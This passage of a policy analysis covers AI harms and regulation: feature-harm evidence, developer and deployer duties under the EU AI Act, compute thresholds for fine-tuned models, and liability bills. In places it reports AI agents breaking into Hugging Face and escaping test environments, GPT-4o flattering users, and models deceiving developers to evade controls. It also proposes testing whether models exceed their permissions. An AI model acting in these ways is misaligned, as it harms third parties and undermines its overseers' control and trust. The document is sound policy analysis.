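The Grok images are a rare case in which researchers could calculate a rate per image. The account posted in public, so they could estimate the total number of images and examine a random sample. Nobody outside the company could do the same for Grok's private app. To calculate rates for other products, regulators would need companies to report incidents along with how many people use each product and for what. Even a rough figure, such as the number of conversations with users under 18, would make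 incident counts much more useful.

Incident reports are useful even without incident rates. A single case can prove that a harm is possible, as when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, and a detailed report can help other companies avoid the same mistake. But a count of incidents can't show that one model, use or type of deployer is safer than another.

### Features and harms

The table below rates how well each feature predicts the four kinds of harm. "Supported" means that an experiment, field comparison or before-and-after case showed a clear difference in the harm, or in behaviour closely tied to it, when the feature differed. "Weak" means the evidence is indirect, disputed or confounded by other changes. "Untested" means no study or case described so far makes the comparison.

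| Feature | Misuse | Error and discrimination | Harm to the user | Loss of control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Architecture | Untested | Weak: linked to shared errors | Untested | Untested |
| Training compute | Weak: no reliable link to persuasion among commercial models | Weak: predicts test scores | Untested | Untested |
| Measured capability | Weak: hacking tests, but no rates of attack | Supported, if tested on the actual task: Epic's two versions | Untested | Weak: single incidents |
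| Post-training | Supported: persuasion | Weak: Epic's local tuning came with other changes | Supported: GPT-4o's flattery | Untested |
| Instructions and safeguards | Supported: Fable's hacking tests | Weak: persuasive instructions reduced accuracy | Weak: partial fix for GPT-4o | Untested |
| Tools and permissions | Supported: Grok's image editing | Untested | Weak: ChatGPT's memory | Weak: agents with internet access |
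| Users and people affected | Weak: access limited to selected customers | Supported: Epic's original model at four sites | Weak: lawsuits over minors | Untested |
| Human review | Untested | Weak: mixed evidence from the Dutch student checks | Untested | Untested |
| Scale of use | Supported for total harm: Grok's images | Weak: simulated job market | Untested | Untested |

No cell for architecture or compute is marked "supported", but a gap in the evidence doesn't prove that they are irrelevant. Most of the better evidence concerns features that companies can change quickly and publicly. Few researchers can afford to train two large models that differ only in design.

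There is also little evidence that human review works, even though many laws rely on it. Wong and colleagues measured how often the sepsis alerts were right, but not whether nurses caught the wrong ones. A hospital could study this by showing staff a mix of correct and incorrect rankings of past cases and varying the time they have to check each one.

The column for loss of control would be the easiest to improve. Researchers could give four models the same 100 tasks on a sealed network, with three levels of permission, and count how often each model exceeded its permissions. That would take 1,200 runs and put no outsiders at risk. Models might behave better because they recognised the test, but the researchers would at least learn whether removing a permission prevents more of these violations than changing the model does.

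## Dividing duties between developer and deployer

Epic trained the sepsis model, but each hospital chose its own alert threshold, and a mistake by either could leave a sick patient untreated. Most regimes handle this divided control by combining triggers. The EU's AI Act, for example, covers a large language model because of its training compute and a hiring tool built on that model because of its use. When a law covers several companies in one supply chain, legislators have to decide what each must do.

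A sensible principle is to give a duty to whoever can prevent the harm most cheaply and has the information to do it. Legal economists call this party the "cheapest cost avoider". Suppose 1,000 companies use a language model that sometimes drops the word "no" from its summaries. The developer could correct the model for €2 million. If each customer added a second check for €10,000, they would spend €10 million altogether, so the developer should have the duty. But suppose one customer is a clinic that sends the summaries straight to patients. The clinic should have the duty to check them first, because a doctor could do so for €20,000 a year, whereas the developer may not know that the clinic uses its model.

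Sometimes the organization that could deal with a problem most cheaply doesn't know about it. For example, a hospital may not know that its model misreads abbreviated notes. The law could require the developer either to fix the model or to warn the hospital, and a warning is usually much cheaper.

### What each company controls

Only the developer decides what data goes into training and which dangerous capabilities it tries to remove before release. A recruiter that deploys the finished model, for example, cannot change whether virology papers were in the training data. The developer is also the only party that can protect weights it has not shared.

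The deployer decides what the system is for, who may use it, which tools it can operate and whether a person checks its output. The model's developer cannot know, for example, how long a nurse will have to question the system's ranking.

Developers and deployers can both write instructions and add filters. Developers can also forbid certain uses in their terms or choose their customers, as Anthropic did with Mythos. Publishing the weights gives most of the developer's remaining control to deployers. A company that trains a model and also runs the product, as xAI did with Grok, controls nearly everything and has both sets of duties.

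### Passing information downstream

The AI Act requires developers to give their customers some of the information those customers lack. According to the European Commission, the documentation required by Article 53 covers a general-purpose model's intended tasks, the uses its developer allows, its architecture and size, the infrastructure it needs, and the type and origin of its training data. The developer must provide this without waiting for a request and keep it up to date. A hospital could read all of it and still not know how often the model misreads triage notes, so it has to test the model on its own notes to find out.

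The Act also requires anyone who supplies a model, tool or component for a high-risk system to make a written agreement with the system's provider, according to the current text in the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 25*. The agreement must specify the information, technical access and other help that the provider needs to comply with the Act. The AI Office may publish free, voluntary standard terms. These would help a small company that cannot afford to negotiate with a large developer, but the developer could refuse them.

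Suppliers of free open-source components don't need such an agreement unless the component is a general-purpose model. This fits awkwardly with the open-source exemption in Article 53. A developer that publishes a modest open model doesn't have to give its users documentation, but if a start-up builds a hiring tool on the model, the two companies are supposed to have a written agreement, even if the developer has never heard of the start-up.

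### When a deployer becomes a provider

All four deployers in the earlier example build their own systems, so EU law would normally treat the recruiter and the hospital as providers of high-risk systems as well as deployers. If they bought finished products, they would have lighter duties, such as following the instructions and assigning competent people to oversee the system. Under Article 25, such a buyer takes on a provider's duties if it does any of the following:

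- puts its own name on a high-risk system that is already on the market, although a contract can allocate the duties differently;
- substantially modifies a high-risk system that remains high-risk afterwards;
- changes the purpose of another system in a way that makes it high-risk.

The last condition applies to an employer that turns a general chatbot into a tool for ranking applicants. This fits the cheapest-preventer principle, because only the employer chose the new purpose. The phrase "substantially modifies" is harder to apply to products that change every few weeks. The think-tank study *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (CERRE, June 2026) reports that the AI Office was preparing guidelines on modifications and responsibilities along the supply chain.

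The original provider is no longer responsible for that system but has to help the new provider. The July 2026 amendments specify that this help can include enough technical documentation to assess compliance, warnings about known limitations and failure modes, and access for testing.

A provider can avoid having to help by clearly specifying that nobody may turn its system into a high-risk one. This is fair to a company that sells a grammar checker and never meant it for hiring, but less fair when the developer of a general assistant puts the same restriction in its standard terms while knowing that managers paste CVs into the chat window. An employer that ignored the terms would have all of a provider's duties but no right under Article 25 to the information it needed to meet them.

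A similar clause can transfer the duties for a model. Suppose an American developer supplies a model to a Canadian company, which builds it into a product and sells the product in the EU. The developer normally counts as the model's provider, but if it has clearly excluded use in the EU, the Canadian company becomes the provider, according to Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked #27* (2025). That company would then have to document a training run it took no part in.

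### The one-third rule for modified models

Fine-tuning changes the model itself, and Orrick's *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025) points out that the Act does not address who must then comply. But under the Commission's guidelines, a company counts as the provider of a modified general-purpose model if its changes significantly affect the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The indicative test is whether the company used more than a third of the original training compute to make those changes.

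Ordinary fine-tuning comes nowhere near that line. The 70-billion-parameter model in the earlier example took 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP to train, and a third of that is 2.1 × 10^24 FLOP. If a customer fine-tunes the model on 100 million tokens, roughly the text of several hundred books, the standard formula gives:

6 × (7 × 10^10) × 10^8 = 4.2 × 10^19 FLOP

This is 50,000 times less than the line. The customer would need about 5 trillion tokens to reach it.

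A company can markedly change a model's behaviour with far less compute than pre-training requires. In *To Regulate General Purpose AI, Make the Model Move*, Engler (2022) argues that someone could make any language model "monstrous" by adapting it to posts from 4chan, a forum known for abuse. Engler offers no measurements, but the OpenAI update that made GPT-4o flatter users shows that a developer can make a model noticeably worse without repeating its pre-training. Some fine-tuning has very little effect, as in the persuasion experiments, so the amount of compute does not distinguish harmless changes from dangerous ones.

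The Commission set the threshold mainly because it does not think every modification should count as a new model. It wants most companies to be able to build on existing models without an excessive burden. Even a company that crosses the threshold has to document only its own changes and the new training data. According to the law firm Slaughter and May, the threshold is based on the assumption that this much additional training will change a model significantly. The Commission expects few companies to cross it now but more to do so in future.

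These are good reasons to use compute to decide who should write the documentation. A recruiter that fine-tunes a model on old CVs should not have to describe trillions of tokens it has never seen. Compute is a much worse way to decide who should check a modified model for danger. If the original model has systemic risk, a company that exceeds the compute threshold also takes on the stricter safety duties. But a company that used 4.2 × 10^19 FLOP to remove an open model's refusals to help with hacking would have none of those duties. The original developer must assess the model's risks throughout its lifecycle, but it cannot recall the altered copy.

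The rule also depends on the original model's training compute, which many customers don't know. If a company cannot know or estimate it, the guidelines substitute a threshold of a third of 10^25 FLOP for models with systemic risk and a third of 10^23 FLOP for others. For the 70-billion-parameter model, the substitute threshold is about 3.3 × 10^22 FLOP, or 80 billion tokens of fine-tuning, which is 1/63 of the normal threshold. Two companies could each use 10^23 FLOP to modify this model in the same way, and only the one that could not estimate the original training compute would become a provider. Developers rarely disclose their training compute, which exposes their customers to the lower threshold.

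Behavioural tests would be a better way than a compute threshold to decide who should check for danger. The modifier could run a short set of safety tests before and after fine-tuning, and take on further duties if the results became much worse. Testing would cost more than calculating compute, and small companies might have to use the original developer's tests. Article 25 already assigns duties for high-risk systems without a compute threshold, based on whether the modification was substantial.

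### Whether deployers can take full responsibility

When the Council wanted general-purpose models themselves to meet requirements for accuracy and risk management, Engler objected that a developer can improve a model in general but cannot guarantee that it will be effective and unbiased in someone else's product. Customers might use the same language model to search legal documents, write advertisements or grade essays. Even good model design cannot determine whether a school should let software grade essays at all. The sepsis studies support Engler's point about guarantees.

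The opposite argument is that developers have to be responsible for their models because deployers cannot inspect what they buy. Engler agrees that customers who use a model over the internet cannot inspect it, and adds that they usually pay by the amount of data they send, which discourages thorough testing. But for high-risk uses such as hiring and medicine, he would make developers hand over the model itself, along with documentation about its data and training. The deployer could then test the model as much as it liked and take full responsibility, and regulators would have only one company to deal with.

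Engler's proposal would work better for a small essay-grading model than for today's leading models. Every hospital with a copy of a leading model would be another place to steal it from, and Engler conceded that his proposal would probably make misuse slightly worse. Regulators could get much of the benefit by making developers give high-risk customers cheap access for testing, without handing over the weights.

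### Developer liability

Legislators can also make a company pay for harm and let it work out the cheapest precaution. According to Hashim and colleagues, the draft SAFE AI Act would hold developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), from the Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, quotes Jacobs, a sponsor, complaining that companies write their own rules while their models break out of test environments and hack other firms. Such liability suits the attack on Hugging Face, where the developer controlled both the model and the test, and the victim could not have negotiated protection in advance.

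Making only the developer liable works less well for the software company's agent. Suppose the agent is likely to cause €100,000 of damage a year to strangers' servers. The software company could prevent this for €5,000 by limiting the agent's internet access, while the developer would have to spend €1 million on retraining. If only the developer is liable, the software company saves nothing by spending the €5,000. The developer could solve this by requiring such limits in its contracts, but it would have to check that customers complied.

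Other proposals divide liability differently. A bill from Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy would make both operators and developers of AI agents criminally and civilly liable for hacking (Graham, 2026, *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say*). The Future of Life Institute (2026), a non-profit that campaigns on AI risks, has drafted a bill for states that would treat frontier developers as manufacturers unless someone else had substantially altered the model. It would also allow joint and several liability, under which a victim can recover the full amount from any responsible company and the companies then split the cost among themselves. This helps a victim who cannot tell whether the training or the instructions caused the harm, which was also hard to establish in the Grok case.

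A stricter draft from the Future of Life Institute (2026) would make developers pay for catastrophic harm even without proof that they were careless, and would exempt deployers entirely. A developer that published its model's weights would be liable for five years for reasonably foreseeable catastrophes, including those caused by modified versions. The draft would also void contracts that make customers reimburse the developer. Voiding them would protect small customers from bad contracts but remove an obvious way to make a careless customer pay.

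The RISE Act takes nearly the opposite approach. Doctors, lawyers and financial advisers would remain responsible for checking the output of the AI they use, and developers would have to publish their models' specifications, PYMNTS reports. Those that did would get some protection from lawsuits. Making professionals responsible for checking output is reasonable when they have time to do it, as a lawyer with an afternoon to review a contract does, but not when a nurse has only a few seconds to question a ranking.

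Liability also has limits wherever it falls. A developer worth €2 billion cannot compensate people for a €20 billion disaster. Ramakrishnan (2026) argues that liability after the event is inadequate on its own, partly because society depends on the developers themselves to discover the risks, and calls for government or neutral experts to check that they do. In Europe, the withdrawal of the proposed AI Liability Directive has led to renewed calls for legislation, according to Jahangir (2026), in *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*

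### The four deployers under four sets of rules

American laws and bills use the word "deploy" in two ways. In California's SB 53, as reproduced by Counsel Stack, a developer deploys a frontier model by making it available to a third party. The July text of the FRONTIER Act, in the Office of Rep. Trahan's *The Frontier Act* (2026), uses the word similarly. But in a liability bill published by the Senate Judiciary Committee, the deployer is whoever uses or operates the product. A hospital that runs a model is therefore a deployer under the liability bill but does not deploy it under California's law.

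In the table below, "deployer" means the company that builds the model into its own service. The table assumes that all four use a closed model that is very good at hacking and exceeds the EU and California compute thresholds, and that its developer has more than $500 million in revenue.

| Company | EU AI Act | California's SB 53 | Order 14409 | Sector rule or other law |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer of the shared model | Document the model, reduce systemic risks, protect the weights | Publish a risk plan, report critical safety incidents | Can offer the model for review before release | No sector rule for the model alone |
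| (a) Recruiter | High-risk duties from December 2027 | None | None | Discrimination law; in New York City, a yearly audit if the score carries the most weight |
| (b) Hospital | High-risk duties from December 2027, or August 2028 if the system is part of a medical device | None | None, but may get help with access to the model for its own security | FDA device rules for the maker of the ranking software |
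| (c) Companion chatbot | Tell users that they are talking to a machine | None | None | Consumer-protection law; companion-chatbot laws in some states |
| (d) Software company with an agent | Usually no high-risk duties | None | None | No sector rule; general law on negligence and computer crime |

Developers have the most overlapping duties. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* compares American and international legislation up to June 2026 and finds four measures for frontier developers that recur. A company that has written a risk plan for California can probably reuse much of it elsewhere, so the overlap may be less of a burden than the number of laws suggests. A federal law might not reduce the overlap. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) describes a June proposal to override state laws for three years, but none of the three main bills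 now before Congress would override stronger state laws.

Several companies also help produce the hospital's ranking, and each has its own duties. This division can be useful because the developer knows the training data, the device maker knows the product and the hospital knows its patients. But each may also assume that another has checked how the model handles abbreviated notes.

The clearest gap is in the last row. None of the AI rules in the table requires the software company to limit what its agent can do, although the company could do so easily and only it knows which servers the agent needs to reach. California's law deals mainly with much larger events. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law?* describes its catastrophic risks as outcomes that could cause more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. Loss of control over a model counts as a critical safety incident only if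 it causes death or bodily injury. If the agent wiped a stranger's database, the developer might therefore have nothing to report unless the event met another part of the definition, such as the model deceiving its developer to evade controls. The July text of the FRONTIER Act counted any loss of control.

Reporting the incident would not guarantee that anyone could explain it. LaRoche (2026) points out in *The Forensic Gap in AI Safety Laws* that state laws require incident reports but do not specify what developers must investigate or which evidence they must keep. Here, the developer might have a record of what the model wrote, and the software company might have a record of the agent's permissions and commands. If either company deleted its records, investigators might never learn whether the training or the permissions caused the incident. Requiring both companies to keep these records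 for a year or two would cost little compared with most of the duties in the table.

The maker of a companion chatbot could limit how long teenagers talk to it, but has a financial reason not to, so the law would have to put a duty on the maker directly.

No one is required to check whether different recruiters' tools make the same errors. Each employer in New York City audits its own tool, and the model's developer usually doesn't learn whom its customers reject. The city could look for shared errors if it required employers to submit their audits and name the model behind each tool.
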